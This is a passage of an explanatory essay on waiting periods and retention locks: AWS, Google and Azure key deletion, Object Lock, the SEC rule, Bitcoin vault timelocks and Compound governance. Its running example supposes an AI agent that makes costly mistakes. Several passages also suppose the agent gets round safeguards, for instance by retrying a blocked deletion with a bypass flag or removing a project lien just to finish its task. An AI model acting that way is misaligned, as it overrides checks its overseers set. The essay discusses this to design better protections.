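The waiting period can also start after the deletion request. A customer can keep copies of a key, called replicas, in other AWS regions, and AWS won't delete the original, the primary key, while any replica exists. If someone schedules the primary's deletion, programs can no longer use it, but its waiting period begins only when AWS has deleted the last replica. Suppose the retailer has a primary key in Ireland and one replica in Virginia, and the agent schedules both for deletion on 1 March, with a waiting period of 7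 days for the replica and 30 for the primary. AWS deletes the replica on about 8 March. The primary's 30 days start then, so AWS deletes it on about 7 April. If the agent forgets to schedule the replica, the primary stays unusable indefinitely but AWS never deletes it.

Deleting a replica key by mistake does much less harm than deleting the primary, because the customer can make a new replica from the primary. The primary can't be replaced, so it helps that AWS deletes it last and starts its full waiting period only after all the replicas are gone.

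### Disabling a key to find out who needs it

AWS blocks the key as soon as it receives the deletion request, so programs that depend on the key fail while someone can still restore it. If AWS had let programs keep using the key during the 30-day wait, most customers would have had no warning. The customer database would have worked normally until day 30 and then failed for good.

The inequality from the first section, D + R < W, shows why this matters. Detection time D has two parts. Write U for the time until a program next needs the key, and N for the time from that failure until someone who can cancel the deletion understands the cause. With the key blocked from the start, D = U + N, and the data survives if

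U + N + R < W.

If the retailer's invoicing program needs the key every night at two o'clock, U is less than a day. If staff then take a working day to trace the failure and an hour to cancel the deletion and enable the key, the total is about two days, well within the shortest wait of 7 days. If the key had kept working until its deletion, the program wouldn't have failed until W had passed, too late to cancel the deletion. Staff could have caught the mistake in time only by noticing the deletion request in a log or an email.

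The retailer gets this early warning through an outage, and customers may be unable to order anything until someone traces the failure. This does serious harm if the shop takes most of its yearly revenue in a few weeks before Christmas, but it is much less harmful than losing the customer records.

The failure may also appear at another company, such as Camunda, which sells software for automating business processes and lets customers protect their hosted systems with their own AWS keys. According to Camunda's *Key state behavior*, a customer's system becomes inaccessible if the key is disabled or deleted, and Camunda can't recover the data if the key is permanently lost. Camunda's support staff might be the first to notice the problem, but only the customer can cancel the deletion, so the time staff spend reaching the right person there uses up part of the waiting period.

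Disabling a key has the same immediate effect on programs as scheduling its deletion, but without a deadline. AWS therefore advises customers to disable a key first and watch for failures. If a program tries to use a disabled key, CloudTrail records the error as a "DisabledException", and the retailer can look for these entries before deciding whether to delete the key. If one turns up after five weeks, someone can enable the key again, whereas the key would already be gone if the agent had scheduled its deletion straight away.

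The log of failures matters more here than the date of last use, because KMS counts only successful operations as use. If a program tries to use a disabled key every night and fails, the last-use date doesn't change. Under a policy that protects keys for 90 days after their last use, the key could then be deleted even though the program was still trying to use it. AWS's *GetKeyLastUsage* also warns customers not to rely on the date alone, because some workflows need a key only occasionally.

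Google gives similar advice and adds a rule of thumb for how long to keep the key disabled: if a process runs every quarter, the customer should wait until it has run successfully without the key. Google also concedes that these checks can't guarantee that nobody needs the key. Google Cloud's *Control key version destruction* describes a setting that prevents anyone in an organisation from scheduling a key for destruction without disabling it first. But as Google describes it, the setting has no minimum time for the key to stay disabled, so an agent could disable a key and schedule its destruction less than a second later.

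### Disks that keep running

Blocking a key reveals only the programs that request it while it is blocked. Some programs that depend on a key go months without requesting it.

The virtual disks described above are the clearest case, and AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* explains why. When the retailer attaches an encrypted disk to a server, AWS uses the KMS key once, to decrypt the disk's data key. It keeps the data key in the server's hardware while the disk is attached and uses it for all reading and writing. If the agent then schedules the KMS key for deletion, the server and disk keep working. When someone detaches the disk, AWS removes the data key from the hardware. The next attempt to attach the disk fails because AWS can no longer use the KMS key to decrypt the stored copy of the data key.

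Suppose the retailer's database server started in March and the agent schedules the key's deletion on 1 June, with the default wait. Orders go through normally all month, and AWS deletes the key at the start of July. In September the server needs a restart that involves reattaching the disk, and the disk won't attach. In the inequality, U is about three months and W is 30 days. The alarm on attempted use would not have gone off during the wait, because nobody tried to use the key.

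The last-use date is misleading here too. AWS says that a disk in continuous operation can show no key activity for months or years and still depend on the key. It tells customers to check that no disks or snapshots (saved copies of disks) rely on a key before deleting it, however long ago it was last used. A retailer that keeps a list of which key protects which disk can do this in a few minutes. It can also test a disk by disabling the key, then detaching and reattaching the disk at a quiet hour. If the disk won't attach, it depends on the key, and the retailer can re-enable the key.

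Even after AWS has deleted the key, the server can still read the disk as long as the disk stays attached, so the retailer should be able to copy the database to a new disk under a different key. But someone has to realise the key is gone before the server is restarted, and a restart is often the first thing people try when a server misbehaves.

Some uses of asymmetric keys also go undetected. Suppose the retailer publishes the public half of a key so that suppliers can encrypt their bank details before sending them. Scheduling the key's deletion blocks the private half inside KMS but doesn't affect the copies of the public half that suppliers already hold. They can keep encrypting without errors, and AWS's alarm can't detect this because the encryption happens outside AWS. The retailer finds out only when it tries to decrypt something, and anything suppliers encrypt after the key is deleted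 can never be read.

### How Google and Microsoft set the wait

The other two large cloud companies also make a key unusable immediately and delete it later, but they divide control of the waiting period differently.

| | AWS KMS | Google Cloud KMS | Azure Key Vault (Microsoft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 7 to 30 days | 24 hours to 120 days (from zero for import-only keys) | 7 to 90 days |
| Default | 30 days | 30 days | 90 days |
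| Who sets the length | Whoever requests the deletion, within any policy limit | Whoever creates the key; fixed afterwards | Whoever creates the vault; fixed afterwards |
| Can anyone end the wait early? | No, but someone can cancel and reschedule with 7 days | No | Yes, with the purge permission, unless purge protection is on |

Google Cloud customers set the waiting period when they create a key and can't change it later, according to *Key version states*. An agent trying to destroy an existing key therefore can't change the wait. But an agent that creates keys could give each a 24-hour wait, leaving one day to catch any mistaken destruction. An organisation can prevent this by setting a minimum wait for all new keys.

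A customer can also choose a wait of up to 120 days, four times AWS's maximum. If the retailer needs a key only for its quarterly accounts, it would need that key at least once during a 120-day wait, but could easily not need it during a 30-day wait on AWS. Few customers are likely to have this protection, since Google recommends the 30-day default unless a customer has a specific reason to change it, and nobody can lengthen the wait for an existing key.

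As with AWS, a restored key comes back disabled. After the waiting period, Google may take up to 45 days to clear the key from its systems and backups, but customers can't recover it during that time. Google also warns that destroying a key can sometimes cause the resources encrypted with it to be permanently deleted, in which case a copy of the key found later would be no use.

The text of Google's guide gives a default of 30 days for restoring a key, but comments in its sample code for the Go programming language still give 24 hours. The comments are probably left over from an earlier default. A programmer or agent relying on the sample could conclude on the second day that it was too late to restore a key, when four weeks remained.

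Microsoft keeps keys in containers called key vaults, and uses soft delete for both the keys and the vaults. Nobody can use a deleted key during the recovery period, but an authorised user can recover it. The default period is 90 days, which Microsoft says gives users enough time to notice an accidental deletion and respond. Trend Micro, a security company, reports that since February 2025 soft delete has been on for all vaults and customers can no longer turn it off.

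The 90-day default is the longest of the three, but a user with a special permission can skip it by "purging" a deleted key, which destroys it immediately and permanently. Microsoft presents the need for two operations as a safeguard, similar to requiring a quorum, because a company can give the delete and purge permissions to different people. The comparison fails if one account has both permissions, because an agent using that account can delete and purge a key within seconds, without waiting 90 days.

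Customers can close this gap with purge protection, which blocks all purges until the recovery period has ended. Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault soft delete overview* describes it as optional and off by default, but most Azure services that encrypt data with a customer's key, including Azure's file storage, require it on the vault. The gap is widest for keys and passwords that a company's own programs fetch directly from the vault, because no Azure service requires purge protection for those.

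Recovering a whole vault doesn't restore its access permissions or its connections to other services either. Azure removes these when someone deletes the vault, and the customer has to recreate them by hand. The retailer could recover its vault within an hour and then spend the rest of the day working out which of its programs used to have access.

For a customer worried about agents, Microsoft's purge protection gives the longest default wait, at 90 days. AWS's fixed minimum is easier to rely on because it applies to every customer-managed key, even if nobody at the company has thought about deletion. None of the three companies' guides gives figures for how many deletions customers cancel, so there is no direct evidence of how often these waits save data.

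### Shutting down a whole project

Google Cloud applies the same pattern to entire projects. When someone shuts down a project, Google stops serving its web traffic, terminates its virtual machines, makes its data inaccessible and disconnects its billing account. A retailer that shuts down the wrong project loses its website immediately, and customers are likely to report the outage within the hour.

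Google's warning emails become important when nobody visits a project. In *Project Permanent Deletion Warning*, iLearn Academy (2023) posted the text of a message from Google on a forum for users of Firebase, Google's toolkit for building apps. The message gave the time of the shutdown (6:27:10 pm on 26 February), a deadline exactly 30 days later (28 March), and the steps for restoring the project. This is far more useful than AWS's alarm email, which names neither the key nor the deadline.

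iLearn Academy posted the message on 26 March, two days before the deadline, and reported that it had followed the steps and still couldn't restore the project. A reply suggested checking that it was logged in with the account it used to manage the project, and the exchange ends there. If this was the first that anyone at the company knew of the shutdown, about 28 of its 30 days had already gone. Besides the permission to restore a project, a watchful colleague needs others to find it in Google's list of projects awaiting deletion, and without them could see that the website was down but not find the project there.

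A restored project also takes time to recover. Google Cloud warns that services may need up to 36 hours to work fully, and that login through Google may need up to three days. Someone has to reconnect the billing account by hand, which may not be possible for the first few hours, and restart some services manually. If the retailer notices the mistake after two days and restores the project immediately, its shop could be down for three and a half days or more. Shutting down a project is therefore a much more disruptive way to find out who depends on it than disabling a key, which someone can undo with a single request.

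Google has safeguards that apply before the waiting period begins. It can warn users who try to delete a project whose recent activity suggests it is important. An administrator can also place a lien on a project, which blocks shutdown until someone removes it. Google Cloud automatically adds a lien to projects that contain Oracle databases. With a lien, a mistaken shutdown takes two steps, although an agent with permission to remove liens might remove it just to finish its task.

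The 30 days don't cover everything in the project. Google warns that some services delete their data sooner, including Pub/Sub, which passes messages between programs, and Cloud Storage, its file storage service. The contents of Cloud Storage may be gone after 7 days, even if the owner restores the project later.

In *Cloud storage bucket recovery after deleting a project*, an undated post on Google's user forum, Arine describes what seems to be exactly this loss. Arine deleted a project whose resources the team thought were unused. Two weeks later they discovered that a web address they had overlooked still served many pictures from the project's file storage. Arine restored the project and reconnected the billing account. Some resources came back, but the storage did not. The timing fits a 7-day limit, but a single forum post is weak evidence, and nobody from Google confirmed the cause.

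The pictures had presumably stopped loading on the day of the shutdown, but it took two weeks for anyone to connect the failure with the deleted project. That would have been soon enough to save an encryption key with a 30-day wait. Cloud Storage users should plan around a 7-day period, so a company whose staff check on an old project only once a fortnight needs a copy of its files somewhere else.

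## Retention locks that forbid deletion until a set date

A second copy of Arine's pictures, kept outside the project under a retention lock, would have survived the shutdown without anyone having to notice a warning in time.

Engineers call this kind of storage "write once, read many", or WORM. People with access can read a file as often as they like, but nobody can change or erase it.

### A date on every file

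Amazon S3's retention lock is called Object Lock. If the retailer stores a file on 1 March with a 90-day lock, S3 records 30 May as the file's retain-until date. When someone asks to delete the file, S3 checks that date and refuses if it has not passed.

A customer can set the date on an individual file or give a whole bucket (a top-level container for files) a default duration, which S3 adds to the time it created the stored file. A date supplied when a file is uploaded overrides the default.

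S3 Object Lock protects a single version of a file. It works only in buckets that keep old versions, so when someone saves a new file under the same name, S3 keeps both the new version and the locked one. In an example from AWS, a file is 15 days into a 30-day lock when someone saves a new version with a 60-day lock. The old version can be deleted 15 days later, and the new one after 60 days.

### Who can override a lock

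In governance mode, deleting a locked file requires both the special permission and an explicit instruction in the request to bypass the lock. This requirement could stop someone who has the permission but has forgotten that the file is locked. However, Amazon's web console adds the instruction by default, so the lock doesn't stop a manager with the permission from deleting the file there.

Impossible Cloud, a smaller storage company whose service accepts the same commands as Amazon's, offers the same two modes but handles this differently. *Using Object Lock*, from the company's documentation, says the console shows an error when someone tries to delete a locked version permanently, and a user who wants to override governance mode has to type a command with a bypass flag. This is better protection for people clicking through a list of files, but it does less against an agent, which probably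 works through typed commands anyway. An agent that gets an access-denied error and looks up the cause will find the flag in the documentation, and if its account has the permission, it can retry the deletion with the flag.

Compliance mode binds even the root user because it has no bypass instruction and no permission that lifts the lock. Root can get past locks that a permission can lift, since it can normally grant itself any permission in the account. Compliance locks are also binding at Impossible Cloud, where the automatic tool for emptying a bucket leaves compliance-locked files behind.

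The one remaining way to delete locked data early is to close the whole AWS account. According to AWS, closing an account that uses its separate backup service, AWS Backup, suspends the account for 90 days with the backups intact. If nobody reopens the account in that time, AWS deletes the backups, even if they were locked. A thief who took over the root login could therefore get backups with a seven-year lock deleted after 90 days, though the owner would probably notice that the entire account had stopped working and could prevent the deletion by reopening it.

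### The rule that made brokers buy locks

Most companies have little reason to want a lock they can't open, but a regulator may want them to use one because the owner of a record often has the strongest motive to alter it.

Much of the demand came from Rule 17a-4 of the SEC, the US securities regulator, which governs how broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves) preserve their records. The SEC (1997) amended the rule to let them use optical discs that recorded data in a "non-rewriteable, non-erasable format", where the material prevented changes. Brokers later asked whether they could use ordinary hard disks with software that blocked changes. StarCompliance's *For the Record 17a-4 Data Storage Regulation*, a compliance vendor's account, reports that the SEC responded in 2003 by setting standards for any storage instead of naming a type of hardware. Object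 Lock is one such software lock, and AWS notes that a consultancy, Cohasset Associates, has assessed it for use under the rule.

Brokers complained that they were paying for storage nobody used. The SEC accepted much of this complaint in *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022). Firms ran their business on systems that changed with every transaction and kept a second, locked set of static snapshots of their records. SEC staff usually asked for data from the working systems because it was easier to search, and wanted the locked copy only if they suspected someone had altered the records.

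Brokers no longer have to use write-once (WORM) storage. Under amendments that took effect on 3 January 2023, with compliance required from 3 May, they can keep an audit trail instead. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) requires the trail to log every change and deletion with its date and time, and to hold enough information to re-create the original record.

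The SEC meant the audit trail to protect records as well as WORM does, but instead of blocking a deletion as a retention lock would, it lets the deletion succeed and allows the firm to undo it, with no waiting period. One commenter pointed out that automated processes often change records, so the final rule also requires the date and time of automated actions, and requires the identity of an individual only "if applicable".

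Further changes are likely, though to a different part of the rule. Proskauer's *SEC 2026 Agenda Key Takeaways for Investment Advisers and Investment Companies* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists a planned proposal to clarify which communications count as business records that brokers must keep. The proposal would affect how much brokers have to store. The summary lists no change to the choice between WORM and an audit trail.

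### Why the clock has to be right

Unlike a write-once disc, a software retention lock depends on a clock, because it protects data on an erasable disk only by comparing the current date with the lock's expiry date. If someone can move the storage system's clock forward by 90 days, every 90-day lock on it expires at once, and the system will accept deletions it should refuse.

This is mainly a danger for companies that run storage machines in their own buildings, where an administrator may be able to set the time by hand. A machine may also take its time from a server on the network, which an intruder could impersonate. Makers of retention storage commonly give the locks a clock separate from the one administrators can set. This second clock counts the time that has actually passed and accepts only small corrections. If the machine is switched off for a month, the clock may fall behind, and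 the locks then last longer than they should. In a bank vault, a slow clock was a serious problem because it kept the bank from its money in the morning. With stored files, a lock that lasts too long is better than one that ends early, because the owner can still read the files and only pays for extra storage.

S3 uses its own clock, which customers can't change, to calculate retention dates from a bucket's default period. But when a customer's program sends a retention date with a file, the program has calculated that date itself. If an agent has to lock a file for 90 days and thinks today is 1 March when it is 30 April, it sends 30 May, and the file is protected for only 30 days. Setting the period as a duration on the bucket avoids this mistake.

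### Locking the wrong thing for years

A compliance-mode lock is itself irreversible until its date. Protection against mistaken deletion therefore brings a new risk, that of a mistaken lock.

Suppose the retailer asks an agent to write a script that saves 2,000 gigabytes of website logs to S3 every night and locks each copy in compliance mode for 7 days. The agent's script adds 7 years instead. The bucket has a default of 7 days, which doesn't help, because the script sends a date with every file. Storage prices differ between services and regions, so assume a round $0.02 per gigabyte per month. Each copy then costs

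2,000 × $0.02 = $40 a month,

which is about $9 for 7 days, or 84 × $40 = $3,360 for 7 years.

Nothing looks wrong for the first week, because seven nights of correct copies would still be there too. The first month's bill is about $620 instead of about $250, and somebody investigates and corrects the script. By then the bucket holds 30 copies that nobody can remove. They cost $1,200 a month, compared with $280 a month if the script had been right, and the total over the seven years is $100,800 if the price stays the same. If someone had checked the date on the first copy the next morning, the mistake would have cost $3,360.

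Correcting the script affects only the copies it makes afterwards. HPE's *Object Lock* guide describes the same rule for the company's storage software, where a changed retention period applies only to files stored after the change. In S3, a file under a hold has no final date yet, but if the customer sets its retention period at two years and then reduces it to one, S3 still keeps the later date.

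The retailer could stop the bill by closing the account, but it would lose everything else stored there. Keeping the locked copies in a separate account makes closing that account easier, both for the retailer and for anyone who steals the login.

Preventing the mistake is easier. AWS lets customers set minimum and maximum retention periods in a bucket's policy, and a 30-day maximum would have blocked the script on its first night. AWS also suggests testing a retention period in governance mode before using compliance mode. In the example, a month in governance mode would have produced the same surprising bill, but someone with the bypass permission could then have deleted the surplus copies.

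The problem is more extreme in AWS Backup, where each backup has its own retention period, which can be set to "Always". If a vault (a container for backups) holds such a backup when the vault's lock becomes permanent, the customer has to keep and pay for that backup indefinitely. Setting a maximum retention period on the vault doesn't prevent this for backups already in it, because the vault's limits apply only to those added later.

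### The delay before a lock becomes permanent

With some locks, AWS gives the customer time to change their mind.

The older example is Glacier, an archive service that no longer accepts new customers. AWS's *Amazon Glacier Vault Lock* describes two steps. The customer first attaches a policy to a vault, such as one that forbids deletions for a year, and receives a lock ID. If the customer sends the ID back within 24 hours, the policy becomes permanent. Otherwise, AWS removes it. AWS's *Vault Lock* adds that the policy takes full effect during those hours, so the customer can test it by trying to delete something.

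In AWS Backup's compliance mode, the customer chooses a grace time of at least 72 hours, during which they can change or remove the lock. When the grace time ends, the lock becomes permanent automatically, and neither the customer nor AWS can remove it while the vault contains backups.

| Lock | Delay before it is permanent | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| S3 file in compliance mode | None | The lock holds until its date |
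| Glacier Vault Lock | Up to 24 hours | AWS removes the lock |
| AWS Backup Vault Lock in compliance mode | 72 hours to 36,500 days (about 100 years) | The lock becomes permanent |

Glacier's 24 hours are a deadline and don't force anyone to wait. An agent that has just received the lock ID could send it back a second later, before anybody else knew about the lock. AWS Backup's 72 hours are a waiting period, because the requester can't shorten them, but they are a short veto delay. A lock that an agent sets at 6 p.m. on Friday becomes permanent at 6 p.m. on Monday, so staff have one working day to notice it.

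Three days is enough to catch some mistakes but not others. A vault lock can include a minimum retention period, and backup jobs with a shorter one fail. If the agent sets the minimum too high, the retailer's nightly backup fails the same night, and somebody may well ask why. A retention period that is too long causes no failure. If a backup meant to last 7 days is set to last 7 years, nothing looks wrong on the third day unless someone reads the settings. The first visible sign comes on the eighth day, when the old backup is still there.

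A longer grace time would help, and customers can choose one. In a walkthrough on its storage blog, AWS sets the grace time to seven days for a vault that accepts retention periods of five to seven weeks. That period still ends a month before the first backup is due to expire, so the customer can't watch one expire correctly before the lock becomes permanent. Eight weeks would be long enough, but during that time a thief or an agent with enough permissions could remove the lock and then delete the backups.

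It is also easy to request the wrong kind of lock from a program. In the web console, the user has to type "confirm" and tick a box. A program sends a single request, and only the "ChangeableForDays" setting selects compliance mode. If the program leaves it out, the lock can be removed at any time. An agent might add the setting as a precaution, to keep the lock changeable for three days, but this would make the lock permanent on the fourth day.

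Companies can limit the damage by setting a minimum and maximum retention period. AWS's *How to enforce Minimum and Maximum Retention Periods* recommends doing this with service control policies, which are rules that a company sets for all its accounts at once. An agent working inside one account then can't choose a retention period outside that range.

### What a lock does when an agent gets it wrong

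If the retailer's database copies are locked in compliance mode, an agent cannot delete them until the lock expires, whatever permissions it has. No other delay in cloud computing protects data this well from a confident, mistaken agent, but an agent that destroys the encryption key can still make the copies unreadable.

The agent can also cause an outage without destroying anything. If its delete request doesn't specify a version, S3 adds a marker that hides the locked file, and programs that request the file by name can't find it until someone removes the marker. In AWS Backup, someone can disable the image used to restore a server, and the restore won't work until someone re-enables the image. Staff can fix both problems if they know where to look.

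A retention lock protects wrong data as well as correct data. Suppose that on 1 June an agent tidying the customer records mixes up the delivery addresses. That night's backup contains the wrong addresses, and S3 locks it like the others. The last good copy dates from 31 May, and its 90-day lock ends on 29 August. If the retailer deletes old copies as soon as their locks expire, someone has to notice the mix-up before then, or every remaining copy will be wrong. For this kind of mistake, the lock works much like a veto delay and has to last longer than it takes to detect the mistake.

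A retention lock preserves data that should never have been backed up. If an agent mistakenly includes customers' card numbers in a nightly backup with a 90-day lock, nobody can remove them until the lock expires. A longer lock gives more time to recover from corrupted data, but it also keeps unwanted data for longer.

A lock also doesn't keep data secret, since people can read write-once storage as often as they like. AWS warns that a backup vault's lock doesn't govern sharing through EC2, its server service, so someone with the right permission can still share a locked copy of a disk with another AWS account. If the agent shares the customer database with a supplier, the supplier can copy it within minutes and will keep that copy even if access is later withdrawn. Customers can forbid such sharing with a separate rule, but AWS advises them to exempt the roles that their backup plans use,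 because AWS Backup itself shares copies when it moves them between accounts. An agent running under one of those roles could still share the database.

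## Timelocks in cryptocurrency vaults and protocol governance

A bitcoin payment is final once it has settled. Bitcoin's ledger, the blockchain, is a public list of payments that thousands of computers keep in sync, with no bank or administrator running it. The ledger records each sum of coins with a short program, called a script, that sets the conditions for moving it, usually a signature from the owner's private key. Computers called miners gather signed payments into blocks and add a block about every ten minutes. Once a payment has settled, only the recipient's key can move the coins.

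The network can check that a signature is valid, but not whether the owner meant to sign. Möser, Eyal and Sirer write in *Bitcoin Covenants* (2016) that whoever knows the keys can move the money instantly, anonymously and irrevocably. Suppose the retailer keeps ten bitcoins and asks its agent to pay a supplier half a coin, and the agent enters 5 instead of 0.5. The retailer can ask the supplier to return the difference, but cannot force a refund through Bitcoin. If a thief copies the key, the retailer has no one to ask. *How to Implement Secure Bitcoin Vaults* (2016), a Hacking Distributed blog post introducing the same work, compares a vault to the phone call that cancels a stolen credit card.

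### Absolute and relative timelocks

Every Bitcoin transaction has a field that sets the earliest time at which miners may include it in a block. The field delays only that transaction, so a thief with the key can sign another one with the field set to zero. A timelock protects the coins only if it is part of their script, where it binds everyone, including the holder of the right key.

Bitcoin's developers describe changes in numbered documents called Bitcoin Improvement Proposals (BIPs). BIP 65 added an absolute timelock, which blocks spending until a given date or block number. BIP 112 added a relative timelock, which counts from the block in which the coins arrived.

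If the retailer puts its coins under an absolute timelock until 1 June, nobody can move them before then. From that date, a thief who copied the key in April can take everything. A relative timelock of 144 blocks would hold the coins for about a day after they arrived, but a thief could immediately move coins that had been there for a month. A vault imposes a new wait on every withdrawal by requiring the coins to move first to a new ledger entry, where the count starts again.

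Blocks are an uneven clock. At ten minutes each, 144 blocks take 24 hours on average, but miners find them at random intervals. If the average rate stays steady, the standard deviation of the total is

10 minutes × √144 = 120 minutes,

so about 95% of 144-block waits last between 20 and 28 hours. Anyone who plans to step in at the last moment could be hours too late.

### How a vault delays a withdrawal

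The most detailed design comes from O'Beirne and Sanders (2023), in *BIP 345*, a proposal to add vault instructions named OP_VAULT to Bitcoin's script language. It uses up to four transactions:

| Transaction | What it does | When someone can send it |
|---|---|---|
| Vault | Puts the coins under the vault's rules | Whenever the owner likes |
| Trigger | Announces a withdrawal to a particular destination and starts the delay | Whenever someone has the withdrawal key |
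| Withdrawal | Pays the announced destination | After the delay |
| Recovery | Sends the coins to a safe place that the owner chose when creating the vault | Until the withdrawal is in a block |

Suppose the retailer puts its ten coins into such a vault, with a delay of 144 blocks. The key to the vault's recovery address exists only on paper in a safe. At nine on Monday the agent uses the withdrawal key to send the supplier 5 coins instead of 0.5. The trigger transaction appears on the public ledger with the amount and the destination, and the other 5 coins go back under the vault's rules. The supplier can't spend anything yet. If the bookkeeper notices the error on Monday afternoon, she sends the recovery transaction, which moves the coins to the recovery address. If nobody does anything, the withdrawal can go through at about nine on Tuesday.

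The delay holds because the withdrawal key can only start this procedure. An ordinary script checks who is signing, while a vault also needs a rule, called a covenant by Bitcoin developers, about where the coins may go next. Möser and colleagues proposed one of the first covenants that could be used to build a vault, with a delay of 100 blocks, or about 17 hours.

The vault proposed by Möser and colleagues also protects the owner if a thief obtains both keys. The recovery key can only move the coins into another vault entry with the same delay, so each recovery restarts the clock without releasing the money. The thief and the owner can both keep restarting it, and neither can spend the coins while the other continues. If the thief always responds at once, the owner of a vault with a 100-block delay has to send a transaction about every 17 hours, or about 525 a year. With a one-week delay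 the owner would send 52 a year, so they say a long delay makes it cheap to hold the thief off. The thief may offer to share the coins, but has to contact the victim to do so, which gives the police a lead.

Hacking Distributed argues that vaults would also discourage theft, since thieves are less likely to steal keys if they expect to lose the coins again. As with the signs on pharmacy doors, this deters only thieves who know about the vault. O'Beirne and Sanders add a protection against kidnapping. If the withdrawal delay is a week and the recovery path has a longer delay, owners can prove that they cannot reach their coins today. A kidnapper would have to understand a Bitcoin script to accept this proof, whereas the burglars at Great Barrington could hear the time lock ticking.

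### Why someone always has to be watching

The delay protects the coins only if someone checks the ledger before it ends. Suppose the bookkeeper looks at 9:00 every morning and a thief triggers a withdrawal at 9:05. When she looks the next morning, there is nearly an even chance that a 144-block wait is already over. If she looks every eight hours, she will usually have at least 12 hours left. Computers are much better than people at keeping up these checks through nights, weekends and the Christmas holidays.

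*Evolving Bitcoin Custody* (2023) gives this job to a watchtower, an automated server that monitors the network and responds to what it finds. In the system it describes, the owner hires one or more outside companies to run watchtowers and gives them a withdrawal policy. If a withdrawal breaks the policy, a watchtower or the owner can send the coins to a more secure store before the timelock expires. The retailer's policy might allow at most one coin a day, paid only to suppliers on a list. It would catch the payment of 5 coins but miss a payment of half a coin to the wrong supplier on the list.

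An owner who notices a theft must also get the recovery transaction into a block before the waiting period ends. When the network is busy, miners take the transactions that pay the highest fees. O'Beirne and Sanders warn that a fee fixed in advance may be too low to get the transaction through. An owner who signed the recovery transaction two years ago is therefore at risk if fees have risen since, and a thief could wait for fees to rise.

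If every watchtower is offline for the whole delay, the theft succeeds a day later than it would have without a vault. Hiring two helps, as a second clock movement did in a bank's time lock, but two that rely on the same data provider can fail together. More watchtowers also mean more false alarms. These do little harm if the recovery address is fixed, because a mistaken or dishonest watchtower can then send the coins only to the owner's own address. The owner still has the nuisance of fetching the paper key before using them.

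In the OP_VAULT design, recovery need not require a signature, so a watchtower could still rescue the coins from a thief after the owner loses the recovery key. However, nobody could then spend the coins from the recovery address. O'Beirne and Sanders suggest adding a simpler way to spend them that becomes available only after a further delay. If a thief steals the recovery key, OP_VAULT is weaker than the design of Möser and colleagues, because anyone who meets the recovery address's conditions can spend the coins there. The owner can make those conditions harder to meet, for example by requiring two of three keys on devices from different manufacturers.

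### Vaults under Bitcoin's existing rules

Bitcoin never adopted OP_VAULT. In May 2025, O'Beirne wrote in *Withdrawing OP_VAULT (BIP-345)* that a newer proposal, OP_CHECKCONTRACTVERIFY, had essentially replaced it. The newer instruction can be used to build the same vaults, is more general and needs a smaller addition to the software. The BIP 345 page now marks the proposal as closed and lists BIP 443 as its proposed replacement.

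*Custody Protocols Using Bitcoin Vaults* (2020) describes how owners can build a vault without a new instruction. The owner creates a temporary key, uses it to sign in advance the transactions that the vault will allow, and then destroys the key. Nobody can then sign any other transaction, so the coins can only follow the paths already signed. One path lets the everyday wallet spend the coins after a relative timelock, and the other sends them to recovery immediately.

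This protection depends on permanently deleting the temporary key, and nobody can check afterwards that every copy is gone. If a copy survives on an old laptop, whoever finds it can move the coins without any delay. The owner also has to fix the amounts in advance and keep the signed transactions for as long as the coins are in the vault, because losing the transactions means losing the coins. O'Beirne and Sanders also warn that coins sent to a vault address a second time are lost. An agent that pays the retailer's takings into last month's address, as it would with a bank account, would therefore lose the money.

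### Changes to a protocol that wait in public

Ethereum, another cryptocurrency network, stores programs called smart contracts on its ledger. These can hold money and pay it out according to their code. A protocol such as Compound, where some people deposit cryptocurrency and others borrow it, is a set of smart contracts. In October 2021 Compound held $18.5 billion in deposits, so a bad change to its code could be very expensive.

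Compound Labs handed control of the code it had written to holders of a token called COMP, who publish proposals containing new code and vote on them. An approved change goes into a governance timelock, a separate contract that prevents anyone from running the change until a delay has passed. According to Blockworks, a cryptocurrency news site, Compound's developers wanted to prevent anyone from rushing malicious code through.

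The delay gives opponents time to organise and depositors time to leave. Unlike the owner of a mistakenly deleted encryption key, a depositor who distrusts the new code can withdraw their money before it runs, without persuading anyone else.

A smart contract does nothing until somebody sends it a transaction, so someone still has to run the change when the delay ends, just as someone still has to open a safe after its delay lock runs out. Who was allowed to run the change mattered a great deal at Sonne Finance.

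### Compound, 2021: eight days of review and nine days of repair

Compound paid its users COMP tokens as a reward for lending and borrowing. In September 2021 token holders approved a change to how it calculated these rewards. The new code had a bug that let some users claim far more COMP than they were due.

| Date in 2021 | Event | Votes for and against |
|---|---|---|
| 21 September | A contributor publishes Proposal 62, which contains the bug | |
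| 29 September | The change runs; within hours of the bug's discovery, another contributor files Proposal 63 to switch off the rewards | 729,781 to 0 for Proposal 62 |
| 6 October | The author of Proposal 63 cancels it after the vote | 1,045,810 to 162,221 |
| 8 October | Proposal 64 runs and fixes the bug | 1,037,107 to 0 |

The faulty proposal was public for eight days, and nobody voted against it. Unlike a blocked encryption key, code in a timelock affects no one until the wait is over, so reviewers could find this bug only by reading the code closely or simulating it. Compound's contributors later discussed more rigorous testing and simulation. A longer wait would have helped only if someone had used the extra days for such testing.

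Once the bug was live, the rules that slowed down bad changes also delayed the repair. Robert Leshner, the founder of Compound Labs, said that no administrator could switch the rewards off and that any change needed a seven-day process. In The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded*, he put the worst case at 280,000 tokens, worth about $80 million, because that was all the contract held. Most of the reward tokens were in a separate reserve.

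By mid-October, according to Compound (2021), users had returned 163,000 wrongly claimed tokens and still held about 200,000, while another 130,000 had been open to wrong claims but remained in the contract. In total, roughly 493,000 tokens had been exposed, more than Leshner's maximum of 280,000. The extra tokens presumably came out of the reserve while the repair was under way, though the newsletter doesn't explain the difference. Tom's Hardware's *Compound Labs Accidentally Gave Away $162 Million of Its COMP Token* probably includes the unclaimed tokens in its $162 million total, since the 363,000 that users claimed were worth only about $109 million at the price of roughly $300 implied by The Block's report.

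The timelock caused only part of the delay. The standard setting in Compound's software is two days, so if Compound used it, review and voting took the other five days of the process. Even without the timelock, the rewards would have kept running for most of a week.

A problem with the first repair also emerged that week. Proposal 63 would have made reward claims fail, breaking other companies' programs that relied on them. Its author dropped it for that reason, and the later fix kept those programs working. Because urgent repairs are new code written in a hurry, they need as much review as the changes they correct.

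A simple model shows the trade-off in choosing a delay. Write a for the number of harmful changes that win approval each year, L for the loss from each, and p(W) for the chance that a wait of W days catches one. Write b for the number of urgent repairs needed each year and c for the money lost each day until a repair runs. The yearly benefit of the delay is then

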